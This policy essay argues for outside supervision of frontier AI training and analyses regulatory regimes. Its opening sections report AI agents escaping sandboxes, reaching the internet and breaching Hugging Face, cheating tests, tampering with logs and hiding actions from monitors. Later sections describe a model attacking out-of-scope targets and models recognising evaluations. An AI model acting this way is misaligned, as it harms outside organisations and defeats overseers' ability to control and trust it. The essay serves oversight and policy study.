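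In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to ordinary training in May. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a software store that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began leaving notes too, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed around that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the board.

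On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the store to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Agents were on the internet again the next day. From 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find material that would help with the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a day later, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own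 systems on 19 July, 11 days after the escape, and linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July.

Researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the safety laboratory Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that the investigators may have missed some of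 the agents' behaviour, because they had only six days on site and looked mostly at one week.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also broken into real organisations, three in all, during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A harmful software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, so the earliest intrusion may have gone undisclosed for three months. Meta's models reached real organisations during testing too, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so carelessness at one laboratory cannot explain them all.

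A rule that applied only after a model's release would have covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack than OpenAI's internal research prototype. The version of Sol that customers get also has guardrails that OpenAI believes would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so an inspector who tested only that version would have seen a safer model than the one used in the attack.

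### Which rules applied in July

California's SB 53 was in force and covers models that a developer uses only internally. But it requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt at Hugging Face, and damage of $1 billion seems very unlikely. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could contest almost every part of that definition.

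Even if the attack qualified, the reporting rule would have made little difference. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, well within California's 15-day deadline. The damaging delay came before the attack, when staff knew that agents had escaped their limits but had no duty to tell anyone.

Suppose the law had required a report of any escape from a test environment, with the deadline counted from 5 July. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline, like the one that takes effect in New York in January 2027, would have expired on 8 July, a day after OpenAI resumed the tests. Requiring an outsider's agreement before the tests resumed could have prevented the attack, provided the outsider asked the right questions.

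European law is less clear about internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, applies the company's risk procedures to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get around oversight. The July agents got around oversight, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that its framework excludes such a model.

In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it came four months after the Hugging Face incident.

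### Six points of supervision before release

A supervisor can intervene at six points between the plan for a training run and the model's first use by employees. At each one, the law can leave the decision to the company, require it to notify the government, or require it to get the government's permission.

| | Company decision | Notice to government | Government permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the run | Quick, but the forecasters want the run to go ahead | An agency can compare forecasts with results | Could delay a harmless run because of a guess |
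| Protection of parameters | Staff can fix weaknesses daily | Officials can warn of spies and thieves | Inspectors approve the site's security before a large run |
| Containment of tests | The developer knows its network best | Officials hear of each escape and can warn possible victims | No restart after an escape until officials agree |
| Checks at intervals | Frequent and cheap | Officials can spot a trend across companies | The run waits at each check |
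| Rule for stopping | Staff can act within minutes | Officials can see whether staff followed the rule | Officials approve the rule in advance |
| Internal deployment | Employees get the model immediately | Officials have time to object | Employees wait for approval |

The prototype was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a forecast based on compute would have predicted nothing unusual. It differed because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A useful forecast therefore has to cover what the developer plans to reward. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories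 and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would probably miss persistence too. Forecasts are too uncertain to justify a system of permits, but they do justify requiring notice.

**Parameters.** Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the prototype's family was shut down and the parameters were locked away. Six days later they found and shut down another saved version. A supervisor should start by asking for a complete list of copies and checking it. Requiring permission is more practical for parameter security than for forecasts, because inspectors can judge locks, passwords and staff vetting without predicting what a model will do. Governments already inspect defence contractors this way.

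**Containment.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that after two months of repairs, the teams still found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, but a regulator should assume that others remain.

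The developer is responsible for day-to-day containment, but it should have to report every unplanned escape to officials within a day and get their approval before restarting. Companies might then be tempted to call an escape something else, so the law should define an escape by something computers can log, such as a connection to an address that isn't on an approved list. Escapes during exercises like OpenAI's should not count, because developers would otherwise stop looking for them.

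**Checks at intervals.** Some of the July agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and internet access were available, so training may have rewarded the behaviour that later caused the attack. Test scores alone might not reveal this, so checks should include reading sample transcripts of what agents do during training. However, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, and OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. For routine results, the company should only have to notify officials, because a run with weekly checks would otherwise have to wait for their approval every week.

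On 27 June, whoever was on call had to judge whether to carry on. Under rules that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to three teams, which should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert may take another 30 minutes to issue. In July the agents exchanged about 400 messages an hour on average, so they could still share a good deal before being paused.

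The equipment for stopping a model also matters. OpenAI's kill switch failed during another escape in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers, which is the right default. No government office could decide this quickly, but officials could approve the rule beforehand and test the switch.

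IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees may connect a new model to the internet, company messages, code and internal systems. Once connected, a model that passed its sandbox tests can behave in ways nobody saw during them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

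OpenAI has since required an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before Astra is used more widely inside the company. A model that is extremely good at hacking could cause a disaster even if it is never released to customers. As with release, a short wait before internal use would be enough for most frontier models, and only those at the developer's own highest danger level would need permission.

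### A safety case for one training run

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that operators in dangerous industries have long had to write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, and included decisions to train a model as well as to deploy it.

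On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. OpenAI asks developers to stop rewarding models for cheating, to attack their own sandboxes, and to install monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover internal deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

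A real case might run to hundreds of pages. A very short one, for an imaginary 60-day run, could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent will damage a computer outside the training cluster during the run. |
| Argument | To do so, an agent would have to get out of its sandbox and then escape the monitor's notice. |
| Evidence | After two weeks of attacks by its strongest models, the developer puts the chance of an escape during the run at 1%. The monitor caught 98 of 100 staged escapes, and staff stopped each of those 98 before it could do damage. |
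| Defeating fact | Agents in separate sandboxes exchange a message, or an agent hides an action from the monitor. |

If the two protections fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor would miss half of such agents, the chance of an undetected escape rises to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The staged escapes cannot show which figure is right, because staff can stage only the escapes they have thought of.

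In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood found a flaw of this kind at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The defeating fact is the most useful part of the case, because by naming it the developer commits in advance to what would change its mind. If OpenAI had adopted this case in the spring, the notes that agents exchanged in May would have defeated it almost two months before the attack. Staff would then have had to stop the run or write a better case, and the handling of the 27 June alert would not have depended on one shift's opinion.

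### Who should judge the case

At present OpenAI supervises itself. In its November statement, the company says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about safeguards and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outside evaluators began work at OpenAI that month, but they have no power to stop a run.

The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for binding federal rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. The company has been more cautious about giving anyone else a veto. Under its June blueprint, the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be to evaluate the most capable models but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The November proposal would make companies show that their safeguards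 are adequate before reaching each capability limit, but InfoCom notes that it leaves open who would enforce the limits.

A company has good reasons to want the final say over its training runs. Its engineers understand the system, and an official who does not may block a safe run or approve a dangerous one. But people who have spent a year preparing a run are poorly placed to look for reasons to cancel it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people involved in writing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

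The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a sensible judge of American training runs, if Congress gave it the staff and the power. A notice-and-wait rule like the one for drug trials could give it 30 days to read each case, with instructions to look for a fact that would defeat the case rather than check that every section is complete. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could write a common template, but it should not judge the cases, because its founders would be judging one another's runs and, in effect, their own.

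### How well voluntary pauses have worked

Companies have argued, with some justification, that they can stop without being ordered to. But in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its 2023 promise to pause. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

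The change is understandable, given what a company could lose by pausing alone, but the promise no longer applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

The following summer, both companies had reasons to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives details of the company's first pause, and Anthropic described its own in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

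| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, by August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking | It followed the intrusions disclosed on 30 July | On 20 September a model in training got past internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and all use of the prototype | External hacking tests, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days |
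| What continued | Smaller training runs, and work that met new security rules | Training outside those environments | Products for customers, and exercises in which agents attacked the new defences |
| Who decided to restart | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What has happened since | The largest run began on 28 August, and another model escaped on 20 September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion in September | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |

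These pauses were more than publicity. OpenAI held back its largest run, and its monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's August pause also had some basis in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for models at the critical level. Anthropic stopped some of its work six months after weakening its promise to do so. It has since delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, though InfoCom reports that Anthropic says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

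Yet OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent the September escape. Both companies chose what to stop and for how long, and no American statute gave officials a say in when they restarted. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This argument is fair and applies to restarting as much as to stopping, because a paused company loses ground to competitors every day until it resumes.

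OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had found in their pilot review. If OpenAI had needed approval to restart, an official could have asked for that verification before the models were running again.

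## Checking what developers claim about safety

When OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, the public had only the company's word that its repairs worked. An independent check would have required someone with access to OpenAI's systems, the skill to understand them and no stake in the result. Governments and companies have since proposed or set up several kinds of outside check, which differ most in what happens when the checker finds a claim is false.

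### What a checker needs

A checker needs access to the model and to the company's records. Access to the version sold to customers is not enough, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and much of the evidence is in internal transcripts. The checker should also choose which transcripts to read, because a company that chooses them can leave out the worst without falsifying anything.

Checking safety claims competently is expensive. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust AI Regulation?* that public bodies have to compete with developers for specialists and computing hardware. An evaluator who cannot rerun a test has to rely on the developer's summary of it.

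An evaluator's independence depends largely on where its money comes from. One that gets half its income from a single developer knows it might lose that income if it writes a harsh report, even if nobody says so.

Finally, somebody outside the company has to be able to act on a bad result, or the company can ignore it. OpenAI's outside evaluators cannot stop a training run, but a right to publish without the company's approval would still be useful, because customers and regulators could respond.

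### Ten gaps and five regimes

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law.

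Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a respected testing body, but it has no statutory power and developers work with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in September in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The business committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

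The ten gaps also make a good checklist for other regimes. The table scores the EU's AI Act, Illinois's SB 315, two California bills as their sponsors proposed them in 2025, the White House accord of September 2026, and the evaluators that some companies have agreed to embed among their staff. A "yes" means that a rule exists, whether or not it works.

| Gap | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
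|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Partly: developers set many of the limits | Partly: developers set many of the limits | Partly: private certifiers would set limits | No legal definition | No |
| Legal power to access models | Yes | Partly: for an auditor the developer hires | No: only developers that apply | No | No: access by invitation |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Partly | Partly: yearly audits from 2028 | Partly: optional certificates | Partly: a promised outside auditor | Partly: where companies agree |
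| Controls on training, testing and internal use | Partly: lawyers dispute the law's reach | Partly: developers assess internal risks | No | Partly: promised internal controls | Partly: evaluators can observe |
| Mandatory, independently scrutinised assessment before release | Partly | Partly: the audit may come after release | No | No | No |
| Mandatory reports of incidents and near misses | Partly: serious incidents | Partly: critical incidents | No | No | No |
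| Power to stop unsafe work | Yes, for models on the market | No | No | No | No |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liability and redress | No: fines, not compensation | No: penalties, not compensation | No: certified developers would gain protection | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Partly: people could report bad auditors | No legal protection | No |

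The EU comes out best, mainly because it alone of the five has a public authority that can both examine a model and restrict it. None of the five deals with models that people have already copied, or gives accident victims a new way to claim compensation.

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), auditors need suitable expertise and must be free of specified conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

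The audit's scope is less clear. Cooley describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole act, but DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the clause, limits it to the section on developers' safety frameworks. The narrower reading seems safer. The difference matters because an auditor confined to the framework would check only whether a company had kept its own promises, so a company that promised very little could get an excellent report. Latham & Watkins notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty for a repeat violation is at most $3 million.

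SB 813, from California senator Jerry McNerney, would have state-approved private bodies certify models and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This protection would encourage developers to seek certification without requiring it, but they would have an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by anyone on it. The register would make bad auditors easier to spot, but it would not require developers to hire good ones.

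Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could keep a damning audit secret without breaking any law.

The advantage of embedded evaluators over all others is speed. If agents start leaving each other notes in May, an evaluator who sits with the engineers can notice that month, whereas an annual auditor might not read about it until the following spring. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September, and OpenAI pledged to match it, but either company could presumably ask the evaluators to leave.

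### Europe's first cases

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office can also interview a company's staff, and was hiring 38 more employees (KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

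The office sent its first formal questions later that month, probably on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Many of the requests were about copyright and training data. In those on safety, the office asked what access developers gave to outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital, a certification company. The question about recommendations is particularly good because a developer can hire excellent evaluators and then ignore them.

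A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself under Article 92 of the act. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for these tests. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

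In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are getting technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So after four months the Commission had announced no fine, order or finding against either company.

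The case would test whether the law covers accidents that happen before release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on this. The act has research exemptions, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission should pursue this argument, because if companies could treat every test as exempt research, the act would not cover the kind of accident that has so far alarmed regulators most.

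The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois. The Commission's weak point is its capacity to check answers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the means to verify them, for instance on compute use and test results. Thirty-eight new staff is not many when the first round of questions alone went to more than 30 companies.

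The EU has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta did not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta still has to obey the law, but the AI Office will have to assess separately whether its methods are good enough.

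### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents through a secure platform run by the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports. But she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

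A duty to report is therefore only as good as the developer's monitoring, and it also depends on what counts as an incident.

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, like California's law, would not count most escapes that hurt nobody as critical safety incidents.

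The British committee also wants reports of near misses, and aviation offers a model for getting them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. AI developers would need a similar assurance, because a company that expects to be sued over what it reports will define "near miss" as narrowly as it can.

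Employees can fill some of the remaining gaps, because they know what an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. In 2026 former employees told the British committee about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives to speaking up. An engineer who stands to lose $2 million in shares may stay quiet about a message board used by agents, particularly if a manager has said that the problem is being dealt with.

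Illinois requires confidential channels for such concerns and protects employees who use them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The AI Office has also opened a confidential reporting tool. Confidentiality helps less in a small team, where the company can often guess who complained, so the ban on retaliation probably matters more. Lawmakers should also void any contract term that would make departing employees forfeit shares for talking to a regulator.

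### How many clean tests would prove a claim

Suppose that a developer says its agent does serious damage in fewer than one task in a million, and offers a long series of tests without a failure as proof. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

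(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small failure rates, this gives a simple rule:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million such trials.

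A developer could run three million trials in about three weeks if each took ten minutes and 1,000 copies of the agent ran at once. Checking the transcripts is harder. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. The developer would have to use software to read most of them, and if that software missed half of all failures, the number of trials needed would double to six million.

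A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials to make the same claim. It might be tempted to leave out the failure as a technical glitch, or to run five series of tests and publish only the one with no failures. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators register their experiments in advance, which would make either practice easier to detect.

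### Why clean tests can mislead

The rule of 3/n assumes that the trials resemble real use. Imagine that one real task in 1,000 is of a kind that the testers never thought of, such as a customer's network with a badly configured backup server, and that the agent does serious damage in 1% of those tasks. Its failure rate in real use is then at least:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This is ten times the rate the developer claimed, and no number of additional ordinary tests would reveal it.

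Models can also tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by collecting 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asking models which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Human judges did better, at 0.92.

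The study found that the models could recognise tests, but it did not show that they behaved worse when they thought nobody was watching. Those models are more than a year old, though, and much more capable ones have replaced them. In the extreme case that Cohen and colleagues fear, an agent recognises every safe test, so three million trials without misbehaviour give little more evidence of safety than one.

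Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks, with the same messy files and half-finished instructions that customers supply. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, and a large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests. The AI Act helps with this comparison because it requires developers to keep monitoring their most capable models once they are on the market.

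Developers may also change a model after the tests by retraining it, giving it new tools or relaxing its safeguards. Three million trials of the March version prove little about the June version if the later training rewarded different behaviour. The British committee wants any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. A sensible regulator would require only a short set of repeated tests for small updates and save the full programme for changes in training or access.

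### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

Testing is much better at revealing a common danger than at ruling out a rare one. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, were switched off for the tests. AISI gave the model work in a fully simulated environment, where some targets were outside its permitted scope, and checked whether it kept to its task.

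In UK government tests, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will install.

If a model shows the behaviour in 29.2% of runs, ten runs would reveal it about 97% of the time. Ten runs of Sol would miss it about half the time. Evaluators who stop after a handful of runs will therefore catch the models that show the behaviour most often but pass some that show it less often.

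The figures do not mean that Astra attacks somebody in three out of ten ordinary jobs, because AISI had removed a safeguard that customers' versions keep, and the simulation offered opportunities that most work does not. The true rate could be lower if Astra recognised the simulation and treated the attack as part of a game, or higher if it suspected a test and behaved better. Still, the conditions were plausible, since OpenAI's agents had broken into real systems in July with some safeguards switched off.

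AISI had the access and competence to do this work, and as a public body it does not depend on OpenAI's fees. But no British law would have let it delay Astra's release, even if it had thought a delay necessary. OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September, 25 days before the results became public, though the company may well have seen them earlier.

### When users, developers and regulators adapt

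Even a regulator with ample powers may not bother to use them. Alalawi and colleagues study this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best strategy. Their model has three populations: users, who adopt or refuse an AI system; developers, who build safely or cut corners; and regulators, who enforce the rules or don't.

In their simulations a developer earns 4 from a sale, pays 0.5 to build safely and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it. A regulator receives 4 in funding when people adopt AI, spends 0.5 on enforcement and another 0.5 on punishing an offender. Users gain 4 from a safe system. Their result from an unsafe one varies with the danger, and a loss of 4 makes a simple example. If users adopt, the payoffs to the user, developer and regulator, in that order, are:

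| | Regulator enforces | Regulator does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer builds safely** | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 4 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | −4, 2.5, 3 | −4, 4, 4 |

If users refuse, a safe developer loses the 0.5 it spent on safety, an enforcing regulator loses the 0.5 it spent on enforcement, and everyone else, including the users, gets 0.

The regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever the developer does. Without enforcement, developers earn 4 by cutting corners and 3.5 by building safely, so they cut corners. Users then lose 4 each time and give up on the technology. Raising the developer's punishment from 1.5 to 150 would not help, because regulators would not impose it.

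The copying is gradual. A member of one population compares itself with another member chosen at random, and copies it with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

The simulations set β, the strength of selection, at 0.1, so someone who sees a rival earning 1.5 more copies the rival about 54% of the time. Over many rounds in populations of 100, even this slight bias usually decides which behaviour spreads.

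Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only partly. With these numbers, a reward above 1 covers the cost of enforcement and punishment, so regulators start enforcing the rules when developers misbehave. The developers then improve, the regulators have nobody left to catch, and enforcement lapses until developers misbehave again. In the simulations, the reward alone produces no lasting trust if unsafe systems harm their users.

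The paper's more interesting remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a public record of enforcement. A regulator that does nothing then gets a payoff of 0, because nobody adopts AI and the regulator loses its funding. One that enforces gets 3.5 if developers are safe, so enforcement spreads. Developers facing an active regulator get 3.5 by building safely and 2.5 by cutting corners, so safety spreads too, and users get a payoff of 4.

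This works only if enforcement is cheap enough. When Alalawi and colleagues raise the cost of enforcement in their model from 0.5 to 5, a regulator that enforces the rules when developers are safe receives 4 and spends 5, so it does better by doing nothing. Careful users then refuse systems that might have been somewhat useful even if unsafe. This is a good reason to give bodies such as AISI the hardware and staff to make testing cheaper.

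The paper acknowledges that its model does not let users choose between rival systems or developers move to a country with weaker rules, and that it does not fully capture the race between companies. The model also assumes that a regulator's reputation is public and accurate. Most people do not know which agency tested their chatbot, and an agency can look tough by announcing investigations that it never finishes.

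A more basic limit is that the people harmed may not be users. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by declining to adopt OpenAI's prototype. The populations also learn from repeated bad experiences, which does not help with a disaster that happens once.

Later work gives reasons for caution about the remedy. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play the same three roles and found them more pessimistic than the mathematical players. Conditional trust sometimes made cooperation worse. This is weak evidence because language models are a doubtful substitute for people, but nobody has yet tested the original result on real users and regulators either. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often and concludes that easy monitoring is important for helping users trust the right systems. Without it, companies can shift more and more of the risk onto users.

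### How auditors lose their independence

In this game, the regulator's funding depends on people adopting AI, so it resembles a private auditor more than a government agency. A private auditor earns nothing if its client goes elsewhere. Capture, in which a checker starts to serve the company it is meant to check, rarely requires a bribe.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the standard example of an auditor with a conflict of interest. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts, and Andersen did not survive the scandal. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, requiring lead audit partners to rotate every five years, and creating a board to inspect auditors.

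An AI auditor could become too lenient toward its clients without anyone noticing for years. Warning signs would include a long run of reports that find only trivial faults, especially at companies that later have serious incidents, and a developer changing auditors straight after a critical report. A regulator should also check how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, how many of its staff leave to work there, and whether the client gets to edit drafts. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become evidence against them in investigations and lawsuits, which gives them a strong reason to prefer an auditor who softens criticism.

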